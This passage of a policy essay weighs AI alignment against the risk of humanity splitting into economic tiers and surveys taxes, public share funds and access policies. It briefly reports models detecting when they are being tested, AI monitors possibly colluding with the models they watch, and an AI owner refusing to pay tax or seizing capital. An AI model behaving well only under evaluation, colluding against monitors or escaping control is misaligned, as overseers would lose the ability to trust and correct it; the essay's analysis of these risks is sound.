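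Bengio also said in the talk that solving alignment would leave a political problem, because a couple of countries and a few companies could use safe superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Training methods can't determine who owns the AI systems. Technology could still help people oversee the powerful, as Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). An AI monitor could read a huge number of secret documents, and its operators could then erase its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. But someone would first have to make the government give the monitor access.

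Progress on alignment is hard to measure. If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, provided the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly detect when people are studying them, according to Transformer. A perfect score might therefore show only that the model behaves well in tests.

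The economic gap between tiers is easier to measure than alignment. Owners may hide some of their wealth, but statistical offices already publish reasonable figures, so a government can check whether a tax has narrowed the gap. Leverage is harder to measure, and a government could meet any income target while the Riveras lost most of their power.

### Who would have to act, and what they would lose

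The Delphi experts gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for nearly every risk, and thought users and the affected public were the most vulnerable. The same organisations would therefore be responsible for dealing with both misalignment and a split, but they have very different reasons to deal with each.

Suppose ten companies are building advanced AI, and each could run a safety test that delays its profits and costs it $10 billion. Each test lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, of which each company's owners would bear $200 billion. One test is therefore worth $1 trillion to the world but only $2 billion to the owners who pay for it, so each company skips its test. If a law makes all ten companies run the test, the risk falls by ten points. Each company's owners then get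 a benefit worth $20 billion for the $10 billion they spend, so they have a reason to support the law.

The companies in this example have a coordination problem. One of the Delphi experts made a similar point, that people who work at each AI company are in danger from the recklessness of all the others. Another suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by its members, to set and enforce minimum standards. The developers would all want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident that helped turn Americans against nuclear power.

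Now suppose a law takes $10 billion from each company's owners and gives it to people like the Riveras. The owners would be poorer even if their rivals paid too, and coordinating would only help them oppose the law. They might accept it for fear of a revolt or a public backlash, but that fear would fade as machines made other people easier to ignore.

This seems to me the largest difference between the two tasks.

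A well-drafted safety law can leave even the regulated companies better off, whereas a law to keep humanity from splitting into tiers usually has to overcome opposition from people who profit from the split. This difference is smaller between countries, because a government that expects to win the AI race may think it gains from moving fast, and no legislature can impose a safety test on every country.

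### Whether people want the same thing

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found that disagreements about AI don't follow the pattern one might expect, in which arguments about extinction depend on facts and arguments about distribution depend on values. One might expect this because almost nobody wants AI to kill everyone, while plenty of people defend large fortunes. The researchers used language models to break down what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running American interview show. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that don't depend on any other disagreement between the pair.

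| Root disagreements about | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

Values played a small part in both debates. Optimists' and pessimists' conclusions contradicted each other in only 37% of pairs on jobs, compared with 82% on extinction, so many of the optimists and pessimists on jobs could both have been right.

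This is encouraging, because evidence can settle a disagreement about causes or forecasts. But the guests were mostly arguing about whether jobs would disappear, and hardly anyone favours mass unemployment. They might have disagreed more about values if the host had asked who should own the machines. The views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio hint at this. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread by themselves and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms. If AI does eliminate jobs, more of the argument may move to the question of urgent help.

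People also disagree about the goals of alignment, including whose values a system should follow. But a government can require a company to keep its AI under human control without first deciding how much wealth anyone should have.

### How long people would have to correct a mistake

Koçak and colleagues also describe the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that existential risks allow no second chance. A company can recover from a security breach and repair its software, but people who have lost control of a superintelligence may be unable to repair anything. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a serious bug for a century or more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replies that AI will improve gradually, that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that other AI systems would help defend them. LeCun also expects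 breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If that is right, it also weakens the case for expecting a split.

A split gives people more chances to correct mistakes than an alignment failure does. A parliament that sets a tax too low one year can raise it the next. Barak thinks a permanent underclass couldn't last in a democracy, because a government would have to respond if AI caused most voters economic pain, but he worries that democracy itself might not last. Existing laws don't anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying anonymous people on a huge scale. Legislatures and courts have also been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not be able to check a president whose staff work at machine speed.

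Barak's argument offers little to the call-centre worker in Manila, who can't vote in the country that taxes the AI company. Even in a rich democracy, the deadline for preventing a split is when people lose their leverage, which could happen well before the wealth gap is widest. That point would be hard to recognise at the time.

### When safety restrictions create tiers

*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divides the catastrophic risks into chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI. Measures against chaos can make the concentration of power worse. For example, if only approved organisations may use a powerful model, it becomes harder to get for terrorists, but also for everyone else without approval.

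The conflict is clearest with open-weight models. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that publishing a model's weights shares power and helps safety researchers, including his own group. But anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so publishing a model capable of serious harm makes it available to people who want to do that harm.

A company that sells access through its own servers can at least watch for misuse. Suppose one user in ten million would try to get help with a biological attack, and the model's safeguards stop 99% of them. A billion users would include 100 attackers, one of whom would get help. A group of 100,000 vetted users would probably include none. If fear of detection deterred nine out of ten attackers, the expected number who got help from the public model would fall from 1 to 0.1. That risk might be acceptable if the worst result were a broken website, but not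 if it were a pandemic.

Barak accepts that neither strict control nor unlimited distribution would work, and wants restrictions that address specific, measurable dangers. In computer security, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because small organisations such as hospitals could afford constant monitoring of their networks. Slow distribution would then leave them exposed. He is less sure about biological weapons. He sees refusals by AI models as a temporary measure that allows time to put other defences in place, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, because open models will eventually give the advice that other models refuse to give.

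Barak also rejects the idea of reserving the best models for AI companies and national security agencies until the models are safe enough for the public. He argues that these organizations would put the models to the riskiest uses, with fewer outsiders able to notice a failure. If a model is reliable enough to help run an army or train its successor, its makers should be able to sell it safely to everyone else.

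That last step is too quick, because a model in a government building has a few hundred known users, while anyone can try to attack a public one, as Barak partly concedes. His argument also depends on AI monitors not colluding with the models they watch. In July 2026 he thought models weren't scheming in this way, but he couldn't rule out that they would start. He also works for a company that sells access to its models, although he writes in a personal capacity. His point about silent failures is still good, because a secret model could be both misaligned and controlled by very few people.

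Monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy, since a company can't detect a planned attack without examining what they write. Barak would let only AI monitors read the records, with strict limits on what they may report and how long anyone keeps the data. This would protect customers from curious employees more than from a government that changed the limits.

The restrictions on Mythos and Fable in 2026 also raised the question of who should decide who gets access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company that controls access to frontier models can start to see itself as the technology's governor, and argues that even thoughtful, well-meaning people are no substitute for a system of government. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a middle way on open weights, in which AI safety institutes, independent experts and international bodies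 would assess models and define the thresholds for danger. Companies would then no longer judge their own products. There would still be tiers of access, but people excluded from a model could complain to a body other than the company selling it.

### Measures that help with both

Racing makes both problems worse. A company that fears losing its lead has less time to test its models, and a government that fears losing to a rival is less willing to tax or regulate the company. In the Delphi study, precautions reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, one of the largest reductions. A slower race would give researchers more time for alignment and voters more years in which employers still needed them.

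How a government slowed the race would matter a great deal. Barak gives several ways in which a pause could go wrong:

- If companies had to stop training new models but could go on selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended.
- A pause could protect the leading companies from newcomers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested a bomb.
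- Inspectors with enough access to enforce a pause could themselves become a dangerous concentration of power.
- People might waste the extra time. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have taken decades over climate change, and the risks of AI may look more like climate change.

Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040*, which recommends a long delay before superintelligence, also calls for complete openness about research and wide use of AI. Openness would help with both problems because outsiders could see whether a company's internal models were misbehaving and whether the company was keeping a much better model to itself. Better alignment would help too, since a parliament can't use AI to investigate a government unless it can trust the AI.

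Unequal access could also make AI more dangerous. In one scenario Barak sketches, people blame AI for job losses and oppose new data centres, so computing power runs short and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from general use, leaving them only to the companies' own researchers and the security services. China responds by stopping the release of open models and starting a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief military advantage and strikes first.

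Every step here is a guess, and the whole chain is much less likely than any single step. If each of six steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six would be under 2%. But the sketch shows how a split could begin with a safety measure and then make everyone less safe, including the people with access.

### Which problem should come first

People who put alignment first usually argue that extinction is final. Bengio makes this case carefully. He thinks that because nobody knows how likely a loss of control is, and the harm could be as large as human extinction, people should apply the precautionary principle and avoid the risk until they understand it better. He compares AI with geoengineering, which people hold back from because their climate models aren't good enough to show that it would do more good than harm.

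Irreversibility is a strong reason to take a danger seriously, but it also applies to a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. It applies much less to high inequality in a country that still holds elections. The argument therefore supports putting irreversible outcomes first, including some in which humanity splits into tiers.

Where extra effort does the most good also depends on how much it would reduce each risk, not just on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose another billion dollars would cut the chance of losing control by 0.1 percentage points, or the chance of a permanent split by 0.5 points. The money would do more good on alignment only if losing control were more than five times as bad as a permanent split. Many people would say extinction is far more than five times as bad, but someone who expects a permanent split to mean centuries of tyranny might disagree.

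The case for putting the split first is that people neglect it. In the interview with Transformer, Bengio said that the media and the public pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. Nielsen's argument that companies will pay for alignment anyway also supports putting the split first. But specialists don't seem to overlook the problem. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. It ranked second, after weapons and cyberattacks, while misalignment was not in the top five.

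People may worry about the split while work to prevent it still lacks money and staff. Extra effort would be worthwhile only if there was something useful to do, and the Delphi study didn't ask the experts which precautions would work. Bengio himself doesn't conclude that the split should come first. He told Transformer that he was putting all his energy into solving alignment because he wasn't confident enough to leave it to others.

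Others argue for working on both problems together because each affects the other. *gradual paths to collective flourishing* lists "unilateral domination" among the ways the future could go wrong, where one actor or close coalition gets far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. That actor could be a company, a government or an AI, and some of the same measures, such as preventing anyone from secretly building a huge lead, would guard against all three.

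Timing is another reason to work on both problems at once. Suppose a government works only on alignment until 2033 and then turns to ownership, but machines take over most jobs in 2031. By 2033 the Riveras have already lost the power to strike, even if alignment has succeeded. If the government starts with ownership instead, it might spread shares in companies that are about to lose control of their AI.

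The two tasks also compete for staff less than the argument about priority implies, because tax lawyers and alignment researchers can rarely do each other's work. The tasks compete more for the attention of politicians, who may have time for only one large AI bill in a session.

Advice to pursue both aims together doesn't help when they conflict, as they do over access. In that case, it helps to ask which mistake people could undo. A company can publish withheld model weights later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. This favours caution with models that could help someone start a pandemic. However, those who benefit from exclusive access may find reasons to keep it, and a temporary restriction could then create a permanent tier. An expiry date would reduce this danger. If a restriction lapsed after six months unless an independent body found that the threat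 remained, those who wanted to keep it would have to justify it repeatedly.

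## What taxes, shares and public access could prevent

If machines took over the Riveras' jobs, a government could send the family money, give them shares, guarantee them access to good AI or protect their power to change the rules. Most proposals focus on one of these, and each has its own weakness.

| What changes | Typical proposals | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Taxes that pay for a basic income | The government cuts the payment |
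| Ownership | Public funds, shares for everyone, inheritance taxes | People sell their shares, or somebody takes them |
| Access | Public computing power, free use of AI | Richer rivals still have better AI |
| Political power | Voting shares, constitutional rights | Whoever controls the army ignores them |

### Which taxes suit which stage

Governments rely heavily on taxing people's work. In the United States, taxes on labour provide about three quarters of federal revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI replaced workers, this revenue would shrink just as more people needed support.

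*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what could replace taxes on labour. It describes two stages. In the first, a post-labour economy, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. In the second, an economy centred on AGI, autonomous systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes. People would likewise consume a smaller share of output if a few owners were so rich that they reinvested nearly everything.

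Taxes on work lose their importance in the post-labour economy. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, restate Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 52% of output when the capital share is 30%, but less than 10% when it is 90%.

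Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on a consumption tax and pay out the revenue equally. A constant tax on spending works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. At 25%, the Halls could buy $800,000 worth of goods with $1 million. If they let the money double first, they could buy $1.6 million worth instead of $2 million. They lose a fifth either way, so the tax gives them no reason to save less.

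They would also tax rents heavily. A rent is income beyond what was needed to get somebody to invest, such as income from bare land, radio spectrum or a monopoly. Taxing rents doesn't discourage useful investment, but officials may struggle to tell a rent from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. Trammell and Patel add that only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, so taxing them can't raise more than that unless they become much scarcer.

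A consumption tax stops working when hardly any output goes to people. Korinek and Lockwood consider this case by imagining an AI that owns all the capital, and compare taxing it to harvesting a growing stock, such as a forest. Suppose the stock starts at 100 and grows 20% a year after the AI's spending on its own aims, and is taxed at the end of each year. A 4% tax collects 4.8 in the first year and leaves the stock growing at about 15% a year. A 15% tax collects 18 in the first year, but the stock then grows only 2% a year. From the twelfth year on, the lower tax collects more each year, and in the thirtieth it collects 291 compared with 32.

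In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year, regardless of the AI's productivity or aims. If people care more about keeping consumption even between lean and rich years, the best rate at this speed of growth is about 11%. The model assumes that the AI pays. An AI that owned everything and had its own aims might refuse, so people could collect the tax only if they had kept enough control to enforce it.

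Korinek and Lockwood apply this reasoning to the most popular proposals. Taxes on tokens and robot services suit the post-labour economy, provided only final customers pay them. Taxes on computing power and on robots themselves fall on capital and discourage investment, so they mostly belong to the later stage. A robot tax could be useful earlier if it pushed inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but this would stop helping once work had lost most of its value.

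### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think a flat consumption tax would not be enough, because a few people would eventually own all the capital even if the government paid out the revenue equally. They want to spread power as well as income, so they propose a steeply progressive tax on capital itself. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving less than other capital taxes do.

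They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from building more machines. Owners could also move their capital abroad, and full automation would make this easier. A robot factory needs no skilled workers nearby, and it might even operate at sea or in space. Fast growth would also let owners shift their capital quickly just by making new investments elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. At a 5% annual return, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after roughly a decade, but at 100% this would take less than a year.

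Trammell and Patel therefore want every country to adopt the tax. But a country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others and no longer feared their sanctions. They offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor and enforce such an agreement.

Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of the tax even if every country adopted it, because savers could respond by spending their money instead of investing it. In the earlier worked example, investors who demand a 12% return keep adding machines until wages reach 2.8 times their starting level. If a tax takes a fifth of everything machines earn, investors need a 15% return before tax to keep 12%, so they stop at a quarter as many machines, and wages reach 1.75 times their starting level. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would have about 2.3 times their starting wage,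 less than the 2.8 times they would have had without the tax.

This is a strong argument against a heavy capital tax while wages still depend on how many machines there are. Albrecht thinks the tax would fail under full automation too, but the argument is weaker in that case. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, having fewer machines doesn't lower wages. The tax would take money from the owners and reduce future growth somewhat for everyone, but people without capital could still gain from the payments for a long time.

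By the time a capital tax would do the most good, voters may have lost the power to pass one. They could avoid this problem by passing it early, with a rate that stays near zero until capital's share of income reaches a certain level.

### What would still work after full automation

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main policies in a single model. Production in this model needs physical capital, including computers and robots, together with thinking, which people or AI can supply. They consider several futures:

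- If AI remains a tool or automates only some essential tasks, human work stays scarce. Inequality rises for a time and then falls back.
- If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the scarce input. The share of income that goes to owners of hardware approaches 100%.
- If AI systems come to own a growing part of the economy, people may end up fairly equal to one another, but nearly all the growth passes them by.
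- If AI seizes all the capital, human policies no longer matter.

Once AI can do every essential task, only policies that reach the owners of hardware have a strong and lasting effect. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. They also support a basic income, as long as capital taxes pay for it and it rises with capital income. Both could produce similar incomes, but only basic capital changes who owns capital. Under a basic income, the current owners would keep their capital and have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

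*AI 2040* recommends requiring permits to build computers and robots. Governments would sell a limited number and pay the proceeds to citizens. This would work much like a capital tax, but permits would be harder to evade because companies would have to buy them before building anything.

A token tax could reduce inequality at first, because so few people own AI companies. In the model, its effect then fades as software becomes plentiful and earns a shrinking share of income. This conclusion is less certain than the one about hardware, because the model leaves out how markets set prices. A few companies with a monopoly on the best AI might keep earning a lot from it.

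### The case for a token tax

Irwin and colleagues still think a token tax deserves priority in research, because they are concerned with the nearer future. They propose a surcharge on what AI companies bill their customers. Its main attraction is that governments would collect it where the customer is. The Philippines, for example, could tax the tokens Filipinos buy even though it can't tax an American data centre. The tax might not raise much, though. If Filipinos spent $1 billion a year on tokens, a 10% tax would bring in less than $1 per person.

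Companies could under-report tokens, including the hidden ones a model generates while it reasons. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts. If that failed, the government would apply a standard charge for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check the counts from outside or to set the standard charges. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware could avoid the tax entirely unless governments tracked advanced chips. Small countries might face American retaliation, as European countries did when they taxed digital services.

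Taxing computing operations instead would be easier to audit, but revenue would fall whenever models became more efficient. If a company halved the computing needed to build a website, it would pay half the tax for replacing the same human work.

Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers from the tax on tokens, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue without harming production, but it could make access more unequal. The landlord would pay no tax on the tokens used by 400 agents, while the tenant would be taxed on the tokens used by a single agent. The AI service that replaced the call-centre worker in Manila would also be exempt.

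### Funds that pay everyone

Korinek and Lockwood also recommend that governments acquire shares in AI companies early, through sovereign wealth funds. These funds work as insurance because the shares earn a great deal if AI replaces workers, which is when people lose their wages. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but most people still have jobs.

If a fund pays out all its income, each person's yearly payment is the fund's share of the country's capital, times capital's share of national income, times output per person. The table uses invented figures.

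| | Fund's share of capital | Capital share of income | Output per person | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 10% | 40% | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| After growth, fund keeps its share | 10% | 80% | $1,000,000 | $80,000 |
| After growth, fund never reinvests | 1% | 80% | $1,000,000 | $8,000 |

If the fund kept its share, the two Riveras would get $160,000 a year between them, twice what they live on now but only 8% of the average income by then. To keep its share, the fund would need ten times as much capital after growth. If it paid out all its income while other owners reinvested theirs, it would have no more capital than before and would own 1% of the total.

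A fund that holds company shares can avoid some of this, because companies reinvest part of their profits, but that leaves the fund less to pay out. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders under which the government would take half of each large AI company's shares. The fund could pay out 5% of their value a year, which Sanders estimated at about $1,000 per person. That implies a fund worth nearly $7 trillion. The bill forbids selling the shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

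A company could also promise to share any extraordinary profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. Korinek and Lockwood list it as a useful preparation for a post-labour economy. It is easy to agree to because most companies never expect to owe anything. But it's voluntary, and a company with profits that large might have enough power to avoid paying.

### Shares that nobody can sell

Governments have tried to spread share ownership before, with little success. Writing in Social Europe, Milanović says that Margaret Thatcher's "people's capitalism" mostly meant selling council homes to their tenants, and that American employee share schemes stayed small, probably because companies got too little tax relief for them. In advanced and middle-income countries, 77% of households still have almost no income from capital.

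Handing out shares also fails if people quickly sell them, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate basic capital. Some critics of *AI 2040* would apply the same rule to claims on galaxies, and also forbid owners to borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. American law already prevents people from selling their organs or signing away their future Social Security benefits.

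The rule would leave the Riveras with less freedom than the Halls, because the Riveras couldn't sell their shares to start a business or move abroad. Courts would also have to reject private deals that got round the rule, such as $20,000 now in return for thirty years of dividends. If the Riveras could neither sell their shares nor vote them, the shares would be little more than an allowance that rises with profits. Voting rights would at least give them some say in what the companies do.

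Governments could also distribute resources in space in stages. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. One critic would first divide up everything within 1,000 light years and leave each shell beyond that for later. Staging would give people who aren't yet born a chance at a share, and each round could correct mistakes made in the last. It would also slow the rush to get rich before lock-in.

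If each round gave everyone an equal share, though, people would have a reason to copy themselves or have thousands of children before the next one. Whoever did best in the first round might also gain enough power to rewrite the rules. The same approach could work on Earth before space travel, for example if governments sold ten-year permits for data centres instead of permanent ones.

### Public access to AI and computing power

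Income and shares don't guarantee that people can use good AI, because a company or government may refuse to supply it. A government could give everyone a free allowance of AI use. Ten million output tokens a year for each of 340 million Americans would cost $136 billion at Anthropic's price for Mythos 5.2, which is $40 per million. The same allowance would cost about $7 billion with a model at a twentieth of that price. Prices for a given level of ability fall so fast that guaranteeing everyone last year's AI would be fairly cheap.

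A more targeted policy could follow the example of legal aid. A government could pay for a top agent only when someone has a dispute with an opponent who has the latest AI model, such as a tenant facing eviction or a patient challenging an insurer, and only until the case ends.

Existing public schemes mainly help researchers and small organisations. Since 2024, a US National Science Foundation pilot has given researchers computing time, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Irwin and colleagues say researchers should compare a token tax with alternatives, including treating AI as a public utility.

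A single public supplier of AI could cut people off just as a private one could. If the Riveras used a government's AI to plan a protest against that government, the government could watch them or make the AI refuse to help. They would be safer using an open-weight model that a town library ran on its own computers. That model would be months behind the best ones, but the government wouldn't control its advice.

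### What governments had proposed and enacted by late 2026

American tax law still treats AI generously. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits and received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. By mid-2026, progressives had floated ideas from token taxes to a tax on data centres' energy use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) calls Senator Elizabeth Warren a leading proponent of taxing the industry. Three bills set out detailed plans.

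| Bill | Introduced or released | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | June | Take half the shares of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and pay dividends to the public |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | August | Tax large AI companies on their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and create jobs with the money |
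| AI Horizon Fund bill (Kelly) | September | Tax digital advertising, AI use and excess profits, and raise unemployment benefit to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks |

Under Representative Casar's bill, the tax rate would rise with unemployment, and a company using an open-weight model to cut its wage bill would also have to pay, according to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The tax would cover the AI that replaces workers, which the token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues would not. Senator Mark Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor on September 25, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

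The idea of a public stake has support well beyond the left. President Trump said in June that AI companies might give "pieces" to the American public. The government already held stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that no legal mechanism existed for the wider plan to give the public stakes in AI companies. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Amodei has suggested that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman floated the idea that leading AI companies could hand over 5% of their shares. If Sanders's estimate for a 50% stake is right, a 5% stake would pay about $100 per person a year.

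Congress has already enacted a small form of basic capital. The 2025 tax law puts $1,000 into an index fund for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by age 18, when the child can begin to withdraw it.

### If those in control stop paying

Somebody has to keep carrying out all of these policies, and a government that no longer needed the Riveras could stop. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison with oil states as Drago, and conclude that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. That is good advice, but a later government without those reasons could repeal the tax.

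Constitutional rights would make repeal harder, but how much harder depends on what they protect. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. To protect the Riveras, a constitution would have to guarantee the payment itself and tie it to capital income, so that it didn't become trivial as the economy grew.

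Suppose, with invented figures, that each new legislature has a 10% chance of wanting to end the payment. If any one of them could do so, the payment would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 50 legislatures. If two in a row had to agree, as some countries require for constitutional changes, the chance would be about 64%. This assumes that governments obey the constitution, but once machines replace the officials and soldiers who could refuse to break it, a legal right to income is only as secure as the AI that helps enforce it.

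Dispersed ownership could provide some protection that doesn't rely on a single payer. Sanders's fund would not do this very well, because a board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control the public's votes in every large AI company. Sanders wants the board to block decisions that would harm the public, but a president planning a coup could use it to pressure all the companies at once.

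If each citizen held and voted shares directly, no small board could hand over that control. People with tiny holdings rarely vote them, so they would probably need associations to vote on their behalf, much as unions bargain for workers. An association could threaten to dismiss a chief executive, which would replace some of the power the Riveras lost when they could no longer strike. A government could still cancel the shares, and if Borretti is right, aligned machines would keep working afterwards. But cancelling shares would be harder than skipping a payment, because the government would have to take property from nearly every family in the country, including those of its own officials and soldiers.

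Early commitments help most if they change what happens when nobody acts. A tax that rises automatically with unemployment, as in Casar's bill, doesn't need a new vote in the middle of a crisis, and opponents would have to pass a law to stop it. Companies may also give up shares more readily while they are unsure what the shares will be worth. Fixing every detail would be a mistake, though, because the tax that Korinek and Lockwood find best changes from one stage to the next. Governments could fix people's ownership and voting rights and leave tax rates for later voters to adjust.

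These protections would do little for the worker in Manila, who has no rights under the American constitution. A Philippine public fund could buy shares in American AI companies, which would give Filipinos a claim on the profits without a worldwide tax. But the United States could freeze those shares in a dispute, as it and its allies froze Russia's foreign reserves in 2022.
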